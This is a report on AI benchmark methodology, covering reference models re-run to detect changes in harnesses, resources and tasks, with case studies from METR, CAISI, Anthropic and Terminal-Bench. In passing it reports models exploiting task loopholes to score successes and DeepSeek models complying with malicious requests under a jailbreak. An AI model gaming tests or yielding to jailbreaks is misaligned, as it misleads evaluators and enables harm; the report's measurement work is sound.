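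An evaluator can also generate the opponent's answers once and reuse them for years. Those answers pass through the grader but not through the current test software. Suppose an update to that software cuts off long answers, and a new model wins 52% of its contests instead of 60%. The new model looks weaker because the opponent's stored answers are still complete. An evaluator could detect this by running a second fixed model through the whole benchmark each time. If that model used to win 40% of its contests and now wins 33%, something in the evaluation has probably changed.

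### One model in three institutes

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), since renamed NAAIMES, organised the tests as a pilot to compare methods rather than to learn anything new about Llama.

One of the tests was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their results differed by more than five points. Staff exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that the institutes had set different limits on answer length and used different rules to extract the final number. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US result of 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%.

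The pilot is good evidence that a shared open-weight model can expose faults in an evaluation. It worked because several institutes ran the model at once, much as the Dutch quality programme sent the same samples to many hospital laboratories. If Singapore had worked alone, it could have re-run Llama every month, got about 90% each time and seen no sign of a problem. Repeating a test in one place reveals changes over time, but comparing results between places can also reveal an error that was there from the start.

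Other differences came from deliberate choices. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73.3 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The US institute had asked the model to reason first and had spent more time improving the prompt. No one had made a mistake, so there was no single correct score, and the institutes discussed reporting a range of results for different prompts. Testing a shared model can reveal that two set-ups produce different scores, but people still have to decide whether one of them is faulty.

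The network has continued its joint exercises. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes one on safety in different languages, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a third, which covered agents, including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The stated aim was to align methods between institutes, which is different from checking whether one institute's results stay consistent over the years. The 2024 pilot included no plan to run Llama again.

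### Comparison models in US government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, evaluates leading Chinese models for the US government. Its first report on DeepSeek, in September 2025, compared DeepSeek's models with "U.S. reference models". CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* names these as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI used the reference models as competitors to compare with DeepSeek, and did not use them to check its tests.

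CAISI chooses new comparison models for each report:

| Model under evaluation | Main comparison models |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1, leading US models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview |
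| Kimi K3 (July 2026, with the UK's institute) | GLM-5.2, leading US models |

The choice of reference model depends on the question being studied. To compare costs in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) excluded US models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Filtering models this way is reasonable for finding a close competitor, but the comparison model will change whenever prices or abilities change.

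Three of the five evaluations include an open-weight model from an earlier one. These overlaps could make results comparable across reports if CAISI re-ran the older model each time, but in at least one case it probably reused the old results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on eight benchmarks that also appeared in the May report, and all of them match the May scores apart from rounding. Fresh runs would almost certainly have produced some small differences.

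Reusing scores saves work, and it is safe if nothing else has changed. CAISI used the same agent scaffold and token budgets in both reports, which removes two likely sources of error. But for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, the model's developer, and noted that scores were 5–10% lower without it. If DeepSeek's May results came from a different prompt, the comparison reflects differences in both the models and the prompts. CAISI had already run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so it could have tested DeepSeek with Z.ai's prompt.

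CAISI also combines results from 35 models into a single scale of ability. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success depends only on θ − δ. The formula has no term for the date or the test software. If a software update made every task slightly harder to pass, models tested after it would look less able than they are. Rerunning older models after the update would help to separate its effect from differences in ability.

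### Checks that come close to an alarm

Two reports give different scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI reported a score of 21.4% on 8 July 2026, with an uncertainty of 0.9 points. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported 24% for GLM-5.2 and 32% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's lead is 8 points using the later GLM-5.2 score, but almost 11 using the earlier one.

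The institutes do not explain the difference. They may have changed the set-up or the scoring, or done more runs. Chance could also explain it, since 2.6 points is roughly two standard errors if both scores are about equally uncertain. Comparing Kimi's new score with GLM's old one would have overstated the gap between the models by about a third. The institutes avoided this by reporting both models together, although they did not present GLM-5.2 as a check on the benchmark.

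A more common check is to reproduce a score that the developer has published. CAISI did this on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test, for GLM-5.2, to rule out errors in how it was running the models. This check can catch a fault on the first day. But both tests consist of questions and answers, so a matching score is little evidence that the harness for agents works correctly. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and suspects that differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets are the cause.

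NAAIMES recommends the same check to other evaluators, using an "exploratory" set of perhaps two to five questions. That is enough to notice a model that returns gibberish, but not a modest fault. A model that normally gets 90% of questions right would get all five right 59% of the time. If a fault reduced its accuracy to 80%, it would still get all five right 33% of the time.

The speed benchmark MLPerf measures how fast companies' hardware and software can run a fixed model. Its reference implementations specify the model and the quality its results must reach, and companies compete to run it fast. An evaluator could check an inference stack in a similar way, by requiring a reference model to reach its usual score before testing anything new. MLPerf does not check whether a set of AI tasks or a grader has drifted.

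### Official and laboratory guidance

NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. NAAIMES based its advice partly on this draft, including the principle that evaluators should be able to compare results across "models, versions, or time points". For this, it asks them to number each version of an evaluation and keep full logs, including the model version, provider, code and settings. It also suggests comparing results with human or AI baselines when judging what a benchmark measures, but it does not suggest keeping a model to re-run.

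OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between measuring the most a model can do and comparing models under equal conditions. For a controlled comparison, it advises evaluators to keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and to use either one harness for every model or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance. It also advises them to report any changes to these choices between evaluations. As an example of good practice, OpenAI cites METR, which re-evaluated models after moving to new test software.

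The guidance works well for models that an evaluator tests side by side, but it covers comparisons between this year's model and last year's in less detail. OpenAI does not say which old models to run again after a change, how many are enough, or what to do if a closed model is no longer available. It suggests its own open-source coding agent, Codex CLI, as a common harness, but does not tell evaluators to keep an old version of it. If Codex improves between two evaluations, the later model will benefit from a better agent even though the harness has the same name.

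The two aims can also conflict over time. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do should adopt better tools and larger budgets as they appear. In one UK test cited by OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If last year's model was tested with only the smaller budget, part of the new model's apparent progress may come from the extra tokens. Rerunning last year's model with the larger budget would show how much of it does.

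Stricter scoring creates the opposite problem, making progress look slower than it was if evaluators apply it only to new models. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting loopholes, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Evaluators who introduce such reviews for new models therefore also need to review older models' transcripts.

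## Can a re-run reveal a change in the test software?

The simplest way to check an update to the harness is to run one model on the same tasks with the old and new versions. If nothing else differs, any change in the score comes from the update or from chance. Evaluators have tried this with new memory limits, successive releases of a coding agent and a completely new harness, and in some of these re-runs scores shifted by several points. But the same change can raise one model's score and lower another's, so a re-run is better for detecting that an update affects scores than for correcting other models' scores.

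The two runs should take place at about the same time. If an evaluator compares today's run with a score from March, the difference also includes the effects of everything else that has changed since, such as a library that is no longer available online. Keeping the old version of the harness installed avoids this.

### Comparing results task by task

Imagine that a model attempts 200 tasks with each version of the harness, with these results:

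| | Passed with new harness | Failed with new harness |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with old harness | 90 | 22 |
| Failed with old harness | 8 | 80 |

The score falls from 56% to 49%. Both runs used the same 200 tasks, so the evaluator can compare them task by task. The result was the same on 170 tasks, while 22 went from pass to fail and 8 went from fail to pass. Calculated from these paired results, the standard error of the difference (roughly how far chance alone tends to move it) is 2.7 points, and chance would rarely produce a fall of seven. If the evaluator used only the two percentages, the standard error would be about 5 points and the same fall would be unremarkable. That calculation treats the runs as if each had used its own sample of tasks, one of which might have been harder.

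If y and y′ are the results on a task with the old and new harness, and there are n tasks, the standard error is given by

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(y) + \text{Var}(y') - 2\,\text{Cov}(y, y')}{n}$$

The covariance is large when the same tasks are hard in both runs. Subtracting it removes the differences in difficulty between tasks, which would otherwise hide a small effect of the harness. Those differences usually affect the results much more than the harness does. In tests for *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised programming benchmark, the task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%.

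The formula assumes that chance affects each task separately. If a server fault spoils 20 attempts at once, the real noise is larger than the formula gives. An evaluator can measure the real noise by running the old harness twice and comparing the two runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) does this and reports every difference between harnesses next to the difference between repeated runs of one harness.

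Without such a yardstick, small experiments are hard to interpret. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold setting moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. But the comparison used only 15 tasks, so 27 points is four tasks, and the noise in a single run was about two tasks.

Comparing results task by task also reveals changes that cancel out in the total score. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran several models on the same 570 cases in Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK's AI Security Institute, and in a harness associated with each model's family. Qwen's results differed between the two harnesses on 134 cases. It succeeded only in its family's harness on 75 and only in Inspect on 59, so its overall success rates differed by less than three percentage points.

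On one group of cases, GLM failed at almost the same rate in both harnesses, but in different ways. In its own harness, it acted too early 66% of the time and failed to act 1% of the time. In Inspect, it acted too early 29% of the time and failed to act 37% of the time. An evaluator who tracked only the total failure rate would have concluded that the two harnesses were interchangeable.

### More memory, higher scores

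Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes an experiment that varied only the machines' resources. Staff had noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard, and that infrastructure errors were ending as many as 6% of tasks. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container (the isolated environment in which an agent works) exactly that amount, and killed any container that exceeded it even briefly. The leaderboard's hosting system let containers exceed it for short periods.

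Anthropic then ran one Claude model under six resource settings, with the same harness and tasks each time. It gives these figures for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

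Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, fixed the test by preventing crashes from momentary spikes in memory use. The success rate hardly rose, because most of the agents that crashed had not been on track to solve the task.

Beyond that point, the extra resources made the test easier. The error rate fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost four. Even if every attempt that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents using approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

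One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing the standard data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any code. Others program the mathematics from scratch, which needs little memory. A tight limit therefore favors methods that need little memory, while both approaches can work under a loose one. Either setting is valid, but evaluators have to choose one and report it. Anthropic suggests a limit high enough to prevent accidental crashes, but low enough that any difference from the score at the recommended amount is within the noise. For Terminal-Bench, this limit is about three times the recommended amount.

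The experiment suggests that the error count can be more sensitive than the score to a change in the test software. Errors clearly fell between the strict limit and the tripled one (p < 0.001), while the change in the score could easily have been chance. The experiment also suggests that the changes a re-run can reveal depend on how the reference model solves the tasks. If it programs the Bayesian network from scratch, its results would not show that a new memory limit had stopped a target model that installs packages. Anthropic found the same direction of effect in its other models, but the size varied, and it has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

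The effect also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic gave a model up to five times the baseline memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and the score rose by only 1.54 points. SWE-bench problems need less memory than many Terminal-Bench tasks. An evaluator who has measured the effect of a harness change on one benchmark therefore can't assume a similar effect on another.

Staff also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, although they did not measure this. This variation is a reason to alternate between the old and new versions during a re-run instead of finishing one before starting the other.

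### One open-weight model and 35 releases

In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) report the closest existing test of the proposal, at least for harness updates. They ran an open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server and kept it fixed while testing 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent. With each release, the model attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified problems twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

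The share of problems solved did not improve significantly over the 35 releases, but token use nearly doubled. Users of coding agents often complain that an update has made the agent worse, and they usually blame the model. In this experiment the weights and the software serving them stayed the same, so changes to Qwen Code must have caused the increase. Every example of worse performance that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented had passed the developers' automated tests, because those tests check whether the code works and not how an agent behaves when using it.

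If an evaluator caps the number of tokens per task, a test software update that doubles token use won't change the reference model's score as long as the reference stays under the cap. But a target model that reasons at greater length may later reach the cap and fail. Recording the reference's token use would give some warning of this.

Fifty problems are too few to judge a single release. A problem that changes from solved to unsolved in both attempts moves the score by two points, so a dip of four points after one release might be due to chance. The study is more informative about the trend across all 35 releases and about which parts of the agent are risky to change. Results worsened most often after changes to the code that communicates with the model and the code that decides how much of the earlier conversation to keep.

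Re-running a full reference after every release would be impractical. Qwen Code's developers published about ten releases a week, and the developers of OpenCode, another coding agent, published 18. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts a full evaluation of one model at about 1,000 runs and one to two weeks of work, partly because the infrastructure breaks and staff have to restart runs. A more realistic policy is to stay on one version of the agent for months and run the reference before and after each planned upgrade.

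### METR's change of harness

METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the agent will succeed 50% of the time. To calculate this, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of tasks and, at the same time, switched the test harness from Vivaria, which METR had built in 2023, to Inspect.

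To separate the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses. Their time horizons, in minutes, were:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change | Significant difference in task scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% | No |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% | No |

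METR tested significance by pairing each model's scores on each task. Only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR thinks these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including its prompts, and that the Vivaria scaffold happened to suit them better.

The published confidence intervals would not have shown this shift. For o3, they run from 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and from 39 to 150 in Inspect, so they mostly overlap. METR calculates them by resampling both tasks and runs, so they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks. That uncertainty is irrelevant when comparing Vivaria and Inspect on the same tasks. The paired test leaves it out, so it could detect the shift.

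Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, by contrast, rose by a third without a significant change in its task scores. Only 14 of the 170 old tasks took people eight hours or more, so a few results on long tasks could move a strong model's fitted curve a long way. Task scores are therefore better than time horizons for detecting a change in the harness.

Any one of these models would have been a poor reference for correcting the others' results. If METR had re-run only GPT-4o, it would have concluded that Inspect lowers horizons by about a third, and would have multiplied new results by about 1.5 to make them comparable with old ones. That would have raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on Inspect from 164 minutes to 251, although its horizon on Vivaria was 122. If METR had re-run only Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have seen almost no change and missed the effect on o3.

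The comparison did not point to particular broken tasks either. Averaged over the models, scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant for only three tasks, about as many as might occur by chance. METR looked closely at the outliers and found nothing systematic.

### Changing the tasks at the same time

The new suite had 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest.

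With both changes in place, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. As weaker models moved down and stronger ones moved up, the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. Subtracting one reference's shift from every score would have made these comparisons worse, though a fitted line might have done better.

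METR attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to noise, and a relatively small share to the harness. As evidence, it cites three models that it ran on the new tasks in both harnesses. GPT-4o's horizon was 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 56 and 57, and o3's was 116 and 119.

The gap for o3 had thus almost disappeared, which makes it hard to say how much the harness contributed. If METR had changed the harness first, o3's horizon would have fallen by 17%, from 94 minutes to 78, and the new tasks would then have raised it by 53%, to 119. If it had changed the tasks first, they would have raised the horizon by 23%, and the new harness would have added only 3% to reach the same 119 minutes. Some of the discrepancy may be noise, but the effect of a harness can also depend on the tasks. An evaluator who ran o3 only before and after the whole upgrade would have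 seen a rise of about a quarter, but could not have told how much was due to the harness and how much to the tasks.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier results. Some were no longer publicly available. METR ran o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before those models were retired, but only in Vivaria. This version of GPT-4 is apparently the one whose estimate fell by 35%. If so, the new harness did not contribute to that fall.

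Open weights would have solved this problem, but METR also left models out for reasons unrelated to availability. Some models were too far behind the leaders of their time to affect the trend. Others, including GPT-3 and the openly available GPT-2, would have needed major changes to the part of the scaffold that handles tools. An evaluator who rewrites part of the harness to run an old reference model is no longer testing the harness that new models use.

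METR had measured several open-weight models before it moved to Inspect. Its update log lists DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models in June, gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. The entries from January to May 2026 name only closed models, and the forum user louismegatron, who analysed METR's data, also found no Chinese model in the new version. METR's current results therefore apparently include none of the open-weight models. In a separate report, METR judged the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 to be about as capable as the leading models of late 2024, so at least some of the open-weight models could have done a fair share of the tasks.

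Checking a change in the analysis code is easier because it needs no new runs. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less (METR, 2026). Running the old and new code on the same saved results gives the exact effect for every model, including those nobody can run any more.

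### When the same change affects models differently

Comparisons between scaffolds provide more evidence on whether models' scores shift together. Most replace one agent program with another, which is a bigger change than a routine update, so they probably overstate the size of an ordinary regression. They are still a fair test of whether one model's shift predicts another's.

Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model. Epoch says scaffolds matter most for weaker models. If that also holds for scaffold updates, a weak reference model would exaggerate an update's effect on a strong target model.

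Sometimes two models' scores move by the same amount. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified. Switching from a specialised programming scaffold to a general-purpose one lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34% and GPT-5's from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so an evaluator could have used either model's loss to correct the other's score exactly, although Claude lost half of its successes and GPT-5 lost about three-quarters. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points under the same change, so an evaluator who used it as the reference would have overcorrected the other two scores by about 14 points.

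*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar test of three open-weight models on three scaffolds. Changing the scaffold barely affected accuracy for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Only one of their six pairwise comparisons showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. The third model, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower on one scaffold than on the other two. A panel of all three models would have revealed this difference, but GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 alone would have suggested that the scaffolds were equivalent.

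*From Evidence to Action* reports that DeepSeek scored 4.4 points higher in its own family's harness than in Inspect, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower in its own. Averaging the two differences would give a shift of about one point, much smaller than the shift in either model.

How well models agree also varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Its estimate is 0.85 for the hard version of CORE-Bench and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, although the second figure is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that a new harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. An evaluator therefore has to run several models through both versions of the harness on each benchmark to find out how far to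 trust a reference there.

### Checks that need no model

Evaluators can find some faults without running a model. Many tasks come with a known correct solution, which in SWE-bench is the patch that fixed the original bug. The evaluator applies this solution in the task's environment and checks that the grader passes it. Before choosing their 50 problems, Ben Sghaier and colleagues excluded eight of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified because the evaluation environment failed even with the correct patch. Including those eight problems could lower every model's score on the full benchmark by up to 1.6 points.

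The opposite check uses an agent that starts each task, changes nothing in the environment and submits. If it passes, either the grader accepts unfinished work or the environment already contained the solution. The exceptions are tasks where changing nothing is correct. For example, a customer-service agent that should refuse a refund leaves the database in the correct state by doing nothing. The evaluator has to list such tasks in advance or add a check of the agent's reply.

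The correct solution should pass every task, and the idle agent should fail every task that requires action. Because these results are known beforehand, both checks can find a fault that was present from the first day, which re-running a reference model would miss. A single unexpected result is worth investigating, and the evaluator pays for no model tokens, so both checks can run after every update.

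Their weakness is that they skip the part of the harness that deals with the model:

| Fault | Known solution | Idle agent | Fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file needed for the task has disappeared | Fails | No sign | Score may fall |
| The grader accepts unfinished work | No sign | Passes | Score may rise |
| An update breaks one of the agent's tools | No sign | No sign | Score falls if the model relies on the tool |
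| The harness cuts off long answers | No sign | No sign | Score falls if the model writes long answers |
| The memory limit is too tight | No sign if the solution needs little memory | No sign | More crashes, perhaps a lower score |

A known solution also follows only one route through the task. On the Bayesian-network task, a solution written from scratch would pass under a memory limit that stops any agent that installs packages first. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that two scaffolds gave the agent a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the grader used. The mismatch crashed the grader only when an agent rebuilt a component for its own version of Node, and this spoiled 13 attempts. A replayed solution that didn't rebuild the component would have passed every time, and so would a reference model that happened not to rebuild it.

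## Can a re-run show that the tasks have become easier or harder?

Tasks can change even when the harness stays the same. Maintainers repair faulty tasks, add harder ones and retire those that every good model now passes. Other tasks change when a website moves or a software library is updated, and answers sometimes leak onto the internet. An evaluator can run a fixed model before and after such a change to measure how much the change affected that model's score. To correct other models' scores, the evaluator also has to make an assumption about how the change affects models of different ability.

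If the maintainers only retire tasks, an evaluator who has kept the result for every task can recalculate the old scores without a re-run. A model that passed 60 of 100 tasks, including two that were later retired, now has 58 out of 98, or 59.2%. But added tasks have no old results, and a repair can make a task's old results misleading, so both of these changes require running the old models again.

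### Leaked answers and ageing knowledge

Suppose someone posts solutions to 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks in March. A model trained in June may have learned them, but a reference model whose weights date from January cannot have. If the reference is re-run without internet access, it scores the same as before. The evaluator can correctly conclude that the tasks and software still work as they did, but the new model's score may be up to 20 points too high, and subtracting the reference's change of zero does not correct it.

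If the reference model has a search tool, it can find solutions posted online, and its score may rise from, say, 30% to 40%. Running it with and without the tool would show that the gain came from the internet, but not how many solutions the new model had memorised in training.

Fresh questions are a better test for leaks. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a private bank of 220,000 graduate-level questions and draws an unseen set for each evaluation. Its 30-month study of nearly 60 models found contamination that fixed benchmarks could not detect. A reference model could help measure the size of a leak. If a new model beats the reference by 25 points on old public questions but by only 15 on fresh ones of similar difficulty, leaked answers probably account for about 10 points of its lead on the public questions.

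A frozen model's knowledge also goes out of date. Some tasks depend on current facts, such as who holds an office, or require the latest version of a programming library. If the maintainers update the correct answers, the reference model will fail more of these tasks each year, even though a newly trained model finds them no harder than its predecessors did. The evaluator would then conclude that the benchmark had become harder and credit new models with progress they had not made. To avoid this, task writers can ask about a stated date or supply the library's documentation, and evaluators can exclude such tasks from the comparison. Freezing the whole environment also works, but *Benchmarks as Software* notes that this makes a task less realistic as well as more reproducible.

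### Converting one model's shift into another's

Subtracting the reference model's change in score from the target's score does not work in general. If the reference scores ten points lower on the new version and the target scores 95% on it, subtraction implies that the target would have scored 105% on the old version.

Exam boards avoid this problem with the Rasch model, which, like CAISI's scale of ability, uses only the difference between ability θ and difficulty δ:

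$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta - \delta$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of success, measured in logits. When ability equals difficulty, the log-odds are zero, so the test-taker succeeds half the time. Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) reports that, on a single set of questions, Rasch abilities are effectively identical to the usual leaderboard metrics. The Rasch model becomes useful when comparing scores from different questions.

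Suppose a reference model falls from 50% to 40% after a revision, and a target scores 80% on the revised version. Treating each version as if all its tasks were equally difficult gives:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% (0 logits) | 40% (−0.41 logits) |
| Target | 86% (1.79 logits) | 80% (1.39 logits) |

The reference's ability has not changed, so the tasks must have become 0.41 logits harder. Adding 0.41 to the target's 1.39 gives about 1.79 logits, so we would expect the target to score about 86% on the old version. Correcting for the reference's drop in percentage points instead would have given 90%.

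The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The reference's odds of success fell from 1:1 to 2:3, so the revision cut them by a third. The target's odds on the new version are 4:1, so on the old version they would have been 6:1, or six successes in seven attempts.

The two methods differ because a change in difficulty moves a score most when the score is near 50% and less when it is near 0% or 100%. Federiakin (2025) argues in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that average scores can therefore rank models but cannot show how far apart they are. Logits can show the distance if the statistical model fits the data.

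The correction assumes that a single ability determines success on all the tasks, and that every task became harder by the same number of logits. Real changes are often uneven. Suppose that instead of a general increase in difficulty, ten of 100 tasks become impossible because a website disappears, and that these ten were of average difficulty. A reference at 50% used to pass five of them, so it falls to 45%. A target that would have scored 90% on the old version passes none of the ten and scores 81%. The three possible corrections give different results:

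| Correction | Estimate of the target's old score |
|---|---|
| Add the reference's loss of five points | 86% |
| Rasch model | 84% |
| Divide by 0.9, because a tenth of the tasks broke | 90% |

The Rasch model does worst here, and the third correction is right only because the broken tasks were of average difficulty. An evaluator could check individual tasks and exclude the broken ones for both models, but the reference model's results would reveal only the five it used to pass. It had always failed the other five, so its results on them would not change.

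### The Terminal-Bench repairs

The repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 are an example of an uneven change. The audit in *Benchmarks as Software* found that 28 of the 89 tasks were defective, some in more than one way. In 16, the instructions didn't match the tests. Eight had environment faults, mostly too little time, memory or processing power. In 12, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release (the maintainers counted nine in their release notes). The study ran 19 agents on the tasks before and after the repairs, so all 19 can serve as shared test-takers.

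The agents mostly kept their order, although scores rose by as much as 12 points. The best-fitting line through the 19 pairs of scores was

$$\text{new score} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{old score}$$

This line predicts that an agent starting at 40% gains about four points and one starting at 80% gains about five. Individual agents did not follow it closely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored more than seven points above the line, while Codex with GPT-5.4 scored below it. The two weakest agents, both under 40% before the repairs, scored lower after them.

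An evaluator who used only one of these two as a reference would have wrongly concluded that the repairs made the benchmark harder, and would have raised strong models' new scores to compensate. The benchmark had become easier for most strong agents, so their new scores needed lowering. *Benchmarks as Software* attributes the difference to the difficulty of the repaired tasks. Of these, 19 were hard, seven medium and two easy, and making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks.

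The average pass rates on some of the repaired tasks show how uneven the change was:

| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5% | 67% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15% | 67% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% |
| overfull-hbox | 53% | 37% |

The first five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had often solved these five tasks correctly, but the tests had rejected their solutions. On overfull-hbox, a broken build had left the tests without a correct answer to compare against, so they had passed outputs that the repaired tests reject. A single shift in logits does not describe these changes well, because they differ so much between tasks and 61 of the benchmark's tasks did not change.

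Regular re-runs of a reference model on version 2.0 would not have revealed most of the faults. Most of the mismatches between instructions and tests had existed since the release, so they would have affected the reference model's first run as much as its later ones. Re-runs can in principle detect the 12 tasks that changed later, but the per-task results suggest that the effect on scores would have been small. On the eight tasks whose only fault was outside change, agents passed an average of 45% of attempts before the repair and 40% after it. For most of the eight, the maintainers repaired the stored solution, and agents had evidently found other ways to do the task.

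Running the stored solutions worked much better than relying on the study's cheaper AI auditors, which often disagreed about which tasks had changed. Each of the 12 changes broke the task's stored solution. But a broken solution does not mean that the task has become harder for agents, and the evaluator has to run a model to find that out.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 later removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Every current model family had solved two of the removed tasks in all five attempts. Another two had public solutions, two led models to refuse, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The maintainers also gave agents eight hours for every task.

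These changes affect models differently. Removing a task that some models refuse raises the scores of those models and may lower the score of a reference that used to pass it. A longer time limit helps slow models most. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time. The new limit would not have changed the score of a reference that always finished early. The earlier audit found that the effect of a time limit also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with one scaffold than with another, and most of the gap disappeared when agents had up to 32 times as long.

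Terminal-Bench tells users to re-run their models after changes like these. This is safest for models that are still available, but only linking can place a retired closed model on the new scale.

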